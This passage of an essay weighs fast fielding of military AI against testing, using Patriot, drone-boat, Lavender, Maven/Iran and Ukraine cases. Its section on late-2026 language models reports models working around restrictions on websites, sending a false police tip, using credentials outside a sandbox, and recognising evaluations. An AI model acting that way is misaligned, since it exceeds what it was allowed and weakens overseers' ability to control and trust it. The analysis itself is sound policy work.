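- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working.
- The battery had poor contact with the wider air-defence network, because some of its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States.

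A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. No one was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot software mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that an officer told a battery to ready its launchers, not realising that the system was in automatic mode. The battery fired and killed the F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

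John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootings, wrote in 2017 that earlier tests had shown the software misclassifying tracks, but that the Army had neither fixed the problem properly nor taught crews about it. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the identification transponders had also performed badly in many training exercises. It found that crews had learned to trust software meant for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the crews faced nine ballistic-missile attacks, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one flight in 4,000 for a missile, the crews would have seen about ten false missiles, more than the number of real attacks.

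The Patriot had been in service for nearly two decades, so early fielding is a poor explanation for its failures. Haste did contribute to the lack of communications equipment. But testers had found the main fault, and operators never heard about it. More testing would have achieved little if the Army had ignored those results too.

Crews can also disregard a machine that is right. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly shown the plane climbing, but crew members had reported it descending towards them. Later inquiries blamed overwhelmed personnel, as O'Connor recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

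Experiments have measured both tendencies, mostly in civilians. In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew a lot. This pattern resembles the cycle of trust that Horowitz later proposed, although the experiment compared different people rather than following the same people over time. The result also suggests that a short introductory course could make officers more likely to overtrust a new system.

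In a 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, more than 500 students and online volunteers decided whether figures in briefly shown images were enemies or civilians, and whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their answer, and their accuracy fell sharply. Soldiers might resist bad advice better, because the participants had no training and no lives depended on their decisions.

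There is less evidence on professionals. Lamparth and colleagues studied national security experts, but tested how a warning about a weapon's accuracy affected them, not whether the experts would catch a wrong answer late at night.

### Faults that appear when systems are connected

In July 2025 the US Navy tested drone boats from rival companies together off California. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software, another ran into it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated while being towed, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the sea, though he needed no medical treatment. Reuters, which revealed both accidents that August, attributed them to software failures and human error. One problem was communication between the boats' own systems and another supplier's control software.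 The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which made some of that software.

The Wall Street Journal later described another trial, in May 2025, in which more than a dozen boats running Anduril's software rejected their commands, stopped and idled. Their designers intended them to do this in case of a fault. Navy personnel warned in a report that the problems could lead to deaths. Anduril replied that failures in tests are a normal part of developing equipment quickly.

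Stopping is sensible for a faulty boat alone on an empty range, but in a group of fast boats the stopped boat becomes an obstacle, as the July collision showed. A company that tests its boat alone would probably approve the stopping rule and never see the problem.

The number of connections also grows faster than the number of systems. Five systems form ten pairs in which one system could misread the other's data, and ten systems form 45. After an update to one of the ten, testers have to recheck nine pairs.

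The Navy was in a hurry and was already buying one of the models by the dozen. But these accidents happened in trials, where such faults should appear, and the trials gave the Pentagon a reason to pause a contract. The accidents are stronger evidence that boats should be tested together than that they were deployed too early. The same faults would have been much more dangerous if the Navy had first connected the boats in a war.

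### Errors repeated at scale

A targeting program can process names or buildings much faster than people can check them. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a program called Lavender. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers had checked a sample by hand and found the program right about 90% of the time. Some then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list contained as many as 3,700 mistakes.

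The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using AI to identify militants and said that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources and that analysts had to examine every target independently. If the officers were right, testing had worked, because it measured the program's error rate. Their commanders would have known that rate and gone ahead anyway, under pressure to find more targets. In that case, haste reduced the checking of individual names, and testing the program for longer would not have changed much.

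A more accurate system can still do more harm if commanders use it more often. An armed force that carries out 1,000 strikes and picks the wrong target in 2% of them makes 20 mistakes. If new software halves the error rate to 1% but leads the force to carry out 3,000 strikes, the number of mistakes rises to 30.

Somalia may be an example. The United States tried out early military AI there from Project Maven, the programme that led to the Maven Smart System. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm increased after the technology arrived, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. This undermines claims that AI had already made strikes safer. It doesn't show that AI caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and attacked more often.

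### How the United States used AI against Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 involved AI on a much larger scale. Senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Staff can plan a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes instead of hours or days. Maven can also suggest targets and calculate the fuel a strike needs.

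The role of Anthropic's Claude is less clear. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it scanned and summarised documents for Maven. Air Force Times describes a larger role, ranking targets by importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, for *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, that Claude did not draw up target lists.

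These accounts may partly describe the same work. Central Command keeps a list of targets that the United States has compiled over decades. If most of the 1,000 came from that list, the software mainly gathered records and ranked the targets. That would be less alarming than a language model finding 1,000 new targets in a day, but it could still do harm, because software that ranks an old list passes on the list's mistakes.

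One thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which Kane and Chaudhry put at more than twice the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The total reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to a book on Project Maven that they cite, the program can now support 5,000 targets a day.

At that pace people may approve targets without really examining them. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on a target. Proper checking is still possible at that pace with enough analysts. If a check takes 20 minutes, 1,000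 checks take about 333 hours, which 14 posts staffed around the clock could cover in a day. The public doesn't know how many people Central Command assigned to checking targets.

Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems largely worked as programmed. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that his forces had struck most of the targets on the list, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. A test of Maven could have shown how quickly staff planned each strike, but not whether 13,000 strikes would make Iran give in.

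### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 dead. The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March but had not released its findings by late November. According to a CNN report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, the Pentagon also delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. The public evidence therefore comes from leaks, journalists and the United Nations.

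The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a US military investigation had reached a preliminary finding that an American Tomahawk missile hit the school because of a targeting mistake. American forces were attacking the Iranian base next door, which had once included the school building. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

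In September a UN fact-finding mission also found reasonable grounds to hold the United States responsible, and it called the attack a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported the mission's finding that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the missile appears to have gone where planners aimed it. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose.

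Why nobody corrected the mistake is less certain. There are three accounts:

- Years earlier an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site and written a note, but it never reached the people choosing targets because their computer systems did not share data. The Decoder took this from a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation.
- Senior officers ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". Three sources told CNN this, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
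- The United States had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it adequately. This is the UN mission's version, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

The missing note and the ignored warnings are easy to reconcile. The UN mission's version is harder to reconcile with them because a tip about a commander and an old record of a military building are different reasons to attack, although planners could have had both.

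No published evidence shows that AI chose the school, and none rules out a role for AI in the strike. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who had built the target list by hand over many years. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that officers had not necessarily used the Claude-powered version of Maven for this attack. But Futurism noted that in March the military was still investigating whether AI models or other data-processing software were at fault, although officials were already calling the strike "human error". O'Connor mentions over-reliance on AI among the causes given in later media reports.

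Several facts that would settle the matter are not public, including whether Maven displayed, ranked or recommended the school that day, whether Claude summarised any document about it, and how long the last human check took. It is also not known whether a reviewer asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, which could have revealed the school's new walls and separate entrance.

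If CNN's sources are right, haste did help cause the strike, but it was haste in checking the target list rather than in fielding software. That haste also saved little time. At 20 minutes per target, 100 analysts could have checked 13,000 targets in about 43 hours each, or roughly one working week, and the list existed long before the war. Maven could have made the old error more dangerous by letting planners attack so much of the list on the first day. In a slower campaign, somebody might have noticed the school before the strike, though nobody can show that they would have.

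Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the attack, because the school appeared in public business listings and a simple internet search could have found it. This is plausible, but only if someone had set up the software to look for reasons not to strike. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. He is more worried about whether anyone checks the result afterwards than about whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

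### Language models in late 2026

Hegseth's strategy accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment" a month and a half before the war with Iran, and AI developers have since published examples of such misalignment. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. In July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the incident took two months to be detected and reported.

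Anthropic judged the overall impact to be minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In a military headquarters, the same behavior might lead a model to open a file that its user is not allowed to see. Longer testing before release could have found some of these faults. But some appeared during testing, and others appeared only because staff were using the models for ordinary work.

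Newer models can behave much better than older ones. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed test environment, and measured how often its models used passwords or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%. A rule requiring the Pentagon to adopt new models within 30 days would have quickly brought in the worse model, and later the better one.

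The better result may not carry over fully to real work. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside one, so even a very realistic test can give a misleading result. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

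Factual errors remain common in some leading models and rare in others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a question correctly, instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Its results from October and November 2026, with each model at the effort setting the firm tested, were:

| Model | Share of such questions on which it guessed |
|---|---|
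| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These rates cover only the questions the model didn't get right, so they are not overall error rates. If a model can answer 80 of 100 questions and guesses on 59% of the rest, it gives about 12 wrong answers among 92, or 13%. At a guessing rate of 4%, about 1% of its answers would be wrong. An intelligence officer who sees only the answers can't tell which are guesses. The test measures a model's knowledge, so it is weaker evidence about how well the model summarises a report an officer gives it.

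GPT-6.2 Astra, the most recent of the four models, guessed the most. A headquarters that always switched to the latest release could therefore get a model that is better at science but more likely to make up the name of a ship.

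## Should speed be the deciding criterion?

An armed force can also lose people by waiting. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently requested mine-resistant vehicles, and hundreds of soldiers and marines died because the vehicles arrived several years late, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wrote the study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Nobody can name the people a faster programme would have saved, so officials may give those deaths less weight than an accident with known victims.

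### The case for speed

A weapon can deter an attack only if it exists when the other side is deciding whether to attack. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a debate among Harvard students in which one team defended the Trump administration's approach on these grounds. It argued that the greatest danger was falling behind technologically, and that an imperfect strategy now was better than a perfect one later.

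Starting to field a new weapon when war breaks out would probably be too late. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently. The F-16 had been in service for decades, while a new kind of drone would also need factories, spare parts and tactics that don't exist yet.

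Supporters of speed add that some lessons come only from use. CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. The paper overstates Russia's progress when it says that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems, since it has already explained that nobody has fielded complete autonomy and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest. But Russia can also learn a great deal from partly autonomous drones.

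Finally, the Pentagon's approval process suits equipment that rarely changes. In 2012, the US Navy signed a contract for an uncrewed helicopter it urgently needed, the MQ-8C Fire Scout. The aircraft first flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. If a drone's software changes every month, it will go through about 70 versions during a six-year process.

The United States can move faster. A small company called SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract for its LUCAS attack drone in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. But its designers had copied Iran's Shahed, so they started with something that already worked.

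### What Ukraine gained from speed

Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system. It now takes as little as two weeks, according to Steckler. The best-documented benefit is in guidance for small attack drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Russian jamming often cuts that link just before impact. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes new software that flies the drone the last few hundred metres after the pilot selects a target and the drone locks on to it.

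CSIS's March 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully reach a target from 10–20% to 70–80%. Units could then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module for about $300. If a drone costs $500 without the module and succeeds 15% of the time, each success costs about $3,300. With the module, the drone costs $800, and at a 75% success rate each success costs about $1,070.

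Developers can also update the software quickly. They train small models on small datasets, so the models run on cheap chips and developers can retrain them when Russian camouflage changes. Kasapoglu, in *Ukraine Military Situation Report*, writes that data from the front lets Ukraine's algorithms learn in "near-real time".

These results are impressive, but they come from interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, not from controlled trials. The Fourth Law says its module makes a hit four times more likely (Defense One, 2026). That agrees with the CSIS estimate, but CSIS interviewed manufacturers, so the two figures may not be independent. CSIS cautions that precision is not very high and Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

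Ukraine also introduced the software gradually. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The war-reporting site Trench Art dates the software's large-scale use on short-range drones to 2025 and on longer-range ones to 2026. Drones of all kinds engaged 80–85% of front-line targets in 2025, according to the KSE Institute (2025). Most of them still depended on a pilot's skill, so that figure is much better evidence for buying drones than for giving them autonomy.

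Ukraine's fast approvals work because much of the testing happens at the front. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day. If a tenth of them carried the same module, the module would get 3,000 trials in less than four days, enough to detect a fault that occurs once in 1,000 flights, provided somebody recorded the results. A navy at peace would need years to collect that many trials, and it can't learn from combat how its software copes with an enemy's newest jammer.

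In all these results a person still chose the target, but that could change. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI may begin to take the lead in combat decisions in 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). The success of the guidance modules is little evidence of how well such a system would choose targets. The head of The Fourth Law, who might be expected to promote autonomy, said in January 2026 that the state of drone swarming was "overstated".

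### Whether a lead would last

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that competition in AI has no finish line, unlike the space race, which ended when astronauts reached the Moon. In military AI, a country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival or disabling it for good. Otherwise the rival catches up, and the leader may even help it by showing what works. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors now knew the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach.

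*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) also argues that it makes no sense to give up lasting safety rules to gain a lead if leads disappear quickly. It notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

But a short lead could still decide a war that begins during it, and some leads last much longer. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips have stayed ahead of rivals for decades because they depend on factories, huge investments and unwritten know-how. Military drones fall somewhere in between. CSIS found that an adversary can copy a Ukrainian drone's hardware in weeks, but that encryption considerably slows the copying of its software.

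The best reply to Arbel and Tokson is that AI may become able to improve itself, which would make a small lead grow instead of shrink. They doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. If they are wrong, AI laboratories have a much stronger reason to hurry. A navy would still have no reason to field a targeting tool before testing it, because using the tool at sea would not speed up a laboratory's research.

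### Being first and using it well

Steckler groups the obstacles to military AI into eight bottlenecks: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. An army that abolished testing would still have to build drones, train people to use them, and keep them from colliding with its own aircraft and artillery fire.

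The US Army's attempts to combine drones with Apache helicopters show how much results depend on the way a force uses a machine. In Iraq in 2006, a task force chose its mix of aircraft to suit each mission and constantly upgraded its equipment. Its commander said that teaming drones with Apaches raised the success rate from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014 the Army paired Apaches with the Shadow drone, mainly to give the helicopter's crew another view. The Shadow took too long to launch, couldn't fly in weather that the Apache could handle, and gave busy crews more work. The Army tried for about a decade but never made the pairing effective.

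Ukraine's experience supports this view. RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* credits recent Ukrainian gains partly to better drones but much more to combining them with infantry, artillery and other tools. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* predicts that the US Air Force's success will depend on spreading AI tools through the force, not on isolated breakthroughs.

Supporters of speed can reply that troops can't learn to use equipment they don't have. Replicator's drones arrived without new doctrine (official guidance on how to fight with them), which a few units with early versions could have helped write. This is a good argument for giving some units prototypes early, but a much weaker one for buying thousands of drones before those units report back.

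### Tools that troops abandon

Some Army units deployed to combat without their Shadow drones because they had better aircraft available. In 2024, during the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, a warship captain postponed an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Nobody knows whether the update would have helped, but meeting a deadline achieves nothing if captains won't install the product. Kane and Chaudhry expect short evaluations of language models to discourage their use in the same way.

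A Ukrainian soldier took the opposite view of failed equipment, telling Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." When drones are cheap and there are many kinds, discarding the bad ones is a quick way to find the good ones. The loss is greater when the drone is expensive or a unit has nothing else to use.

It also works only if the people who buy equipment learn what the troops have stopped using. The Army kept the Apache-Shadow pairing until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Steckler recommends anonymous channels for reporting failing systems, which would help only if senior officers were willing to cancel a programme they had praised.

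### Errors that nobody can undo

Withdrawing a faulty system does not help once it has accidentally started a war. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* discusses Michael Horowitz's imagined version of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, in which the American ships blockading Cuba carry weapons that automatically fire on any Soviet ship that breaks through. If the Soviets believed this, they might turn back. But a malfunction could sink a ship that had not crossed the blockade line, and updating the software the next day would not undo the sinking.

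Steckler argues that for a country fighting for survival, fielding a system too late can be as deadly as fielding it too soon, because a lost war can't be undone. In the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before it had finished testing the plane. It lost more B-29s to engine problems than to enemy fire, yet relied on them heavily against Japan.

A government at war may reasonably accept such losses. In peacetime, the benefit of fielding a system early depends on a war that may never come, but some of the risk begins as soon as troops start using the system.

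### An illustration: fielding now or a year later

In an example with invented figures, a navy can field a new system now or test it for another year. Victory in a war is worth 100 units. The untested system would raise the chance of victory by four percentage points, so it is worth 4 units if war comes that year. If the chance of war that year is q, the expected gain from fielding now is 4q units.

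Early use also carries a 1% risk of an accident that causes a loss of 10 units, whether or not there is a war. The expected loss is 0.10 units, so fielding now is worthwhile only if 4q is greater than 0.10, or q exceeds 2.5%.

In general, the break-even chance of war is

q = (accident risk × accident cost) / (added chance of victory × value of victory)

| Change to the example | Break-even chance of war in that year |
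|---|---|
| No change | 2.5% |
| Victory is worth 200 instead of 100 | 1.25% |
| A year of testing would remove only half of the accident risk | 1.25% |
| The system adds one point to the chance of victory instead of four | 10% |
| The accident risk is 5% instead of 1% | 12.5% |
| The accident costs 100 instead of 10 | 25% |

If the untested system would make victory less likely, for example because the enemy can easily deceive it, fielding it isn't worthwhile at any value of q.

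A wargame can be used to estimate roughly how much a system adds to the chance of victory, but a game that begins with an invasion can't be used to estimate q, the probability of war. An official who reasons after a lost game as if war were certain is setting q at 100%, which makes the gain from fielding the system now look 40 times as large as the loss.

People can also easily confuse the chance of war in one year with the chance of war at some point. Someone who sees a 20% chance of a war over Taiwan within ten years, with the risk spread evenly, should use about 2.2% for a single year. With the original figures, that person would narrowly choose to wait.

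The navy could also build the system now but keep it in storage for use only in a war. The accident could then happen only in wartime, so the expected loss would fall to 0.10q, which is always less than 4q. On these figures, storage is better than fielding now or waiting. But crews would get little practice with the stored system, so it might add less than four points.

The largest omission is the system's possible effect on the chance of war. Suppose a war does 200 units of harm however it ends. If the new system deters the rival and lowers the chance of war by a tenth of a percentage point, expected harm falls by 0.20 units, and fielding now is the better choice whatever q is. If the system frightens the rival and raises the chance by the same amount, the break-even point rises from 2.5% to 7.5%. Nobody can measure such a small change, so people who agree on everything else can still reach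 opposite conclusions.

### Four systems

The answer also depends on what the system does. A supply-planning tool, which suggests what each truck should carry, is useful every day in peacetime, so fielding it early can be worthwhile even if there is no chance of war. Most of its mistakes waste some money or cause a day's delay, and staff can correct them. Speed is a sensible default for such a tool, as long as staff can still plan by hand if it fails in a war.

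For a defensive interceptor, such as a small drone that destroys attacking drones, how much speed should count depends on where it will be used. At a base that faces attacks every week, the chance of needing it is close to 100%, and people may die for each month of delay. Steckler names stopping a missile aimed at a city as a task where full autonomy can save lives. The main danger is that the interceptor hits a friendly or civilian aircraft, as the Patriot's record shows. Near a busy airport in a country at peace, the same interceptor is much less urgent and an error could kill hundreds of people, so it needs far more testing.

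A target-nomination system, which proposes targets for officers to approve, does most of its harm in wartime. The chance of war therefore matters less than what the system would do if war came. Suppose it raises the chance of victory by three percentage points, a benefit of 3 units. However likely war is, using the system in one would be worthwhile if its mistaken strikes did 1 unit of harm, but not if they did 5. Testers need to know how many wrong targets it proposes and how many of them tired officers approve. They can study both in peacetime exercises without endangering civilians.

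The assumed gain of three points may also be too generous, since faster targeting has not brought strategic success against Iran, as Steckler notes.

An autonomous strike swarm has the weakest case for early fielding. If an accident could start a war, it might do 100 units of harm instead of 10, which raises the break-even chance of war to 25%. In a severe crisis the chance of war might be higher, and commanders would be under great pressure to send the swarm out. But an accident is also more likely when nervous forces are close together. If the chance of war were 30% and the accident risk 3%, fielding the swarm would bring an expected gain of 1.2 units and an expected loss of 3. It would make more sense to build some drones, test them hard on ranges and in exercises, and keep armed swarms away from a rival's forces unless war begins.

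### Between fielding now and waiting

#### Fielding in stages

A force can give troops the safer functions first and add others as evidence comes in. Ukraine has done this with its guidance software, which it used on a large scale on short-range drones about a year before it did so on longer-range ones. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. People controlled all the machines remotely, so the army could try out the tactics before it had autonomous software to carry them out.

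Fielding a system in stages delays its most autonomous functions, by about a year in the Ukrainian example, but the first functions can arrive sooner than if officials had to approve the whole system at once. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, suggests that armed forces could learn from how private companies introduce autonomous products and use customers' feedback in later updates. The comparison has limits, because a unit under jamming may be unable to report anything, whereas a company's customers can report a fault the same day.

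#### Limits on missions

The driverless-taxi company Waymo restricts its cars to roads it has validated, and remote workers help when a car gets stuck. An armed force could similarly confine a drone to one area or one type of target. Such limits take little time to impose once someone has written them, but according to Steckler, rules of engagement for autonomous systems don't exist yet.

If a person has to approve every attack, most of the delay comes during each mission. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for clearance in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers about three kilometres in five minutes and 37 kilometres in an hour. Over the Taiwan Strait, a commander could save time by approving an area and a type of ship in advance, but would then have to trust the software to tell a warship from a ferry.

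#### Testing that continues in service

Continued testing doesn't delay first use, but it takes up troops' time for as long as the system is in service. The US Army's 25th Infantry Division has a 13-person unit, the Lightning Lab, that builds and tests its own drones. CSIS wants the armed forces to experiment with autonomy in exercises now. After each mission, they would study how the system behaved and where it failed before giving it more autonomy. Supporters of speed would get much of the learning they want without waiting for a war.

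THAAD, an American missile-defence system, shows why testing has to continue. It failed several tests in the 1990s, and its manufacturer blamed rushed development and poor quality control. The Army first fielded it in 2008, but it failed tests again after software upgrades as late as 2020.

#### The power to withdraw a system

Ukrainian soldiers can stop using a bad drone the same day. The US Navy grounded its Fire Scout drones for months after a series of accidents in 2020, and decided in 2024 to give them up. Politics can make withdrawal much slower. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire its Global Hawk drone, but congressional committees dissatisfied with its replacement plans have repeatedly blocked the move.

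A force can withdraw a system fastest when it has something else to use, as the Army units did when they left their Shadows behind. A headquarters that has let its human planners go can't easily switch off the software that replaced them. Keeping the planners for another year or two costs money but doesn't delay the software.
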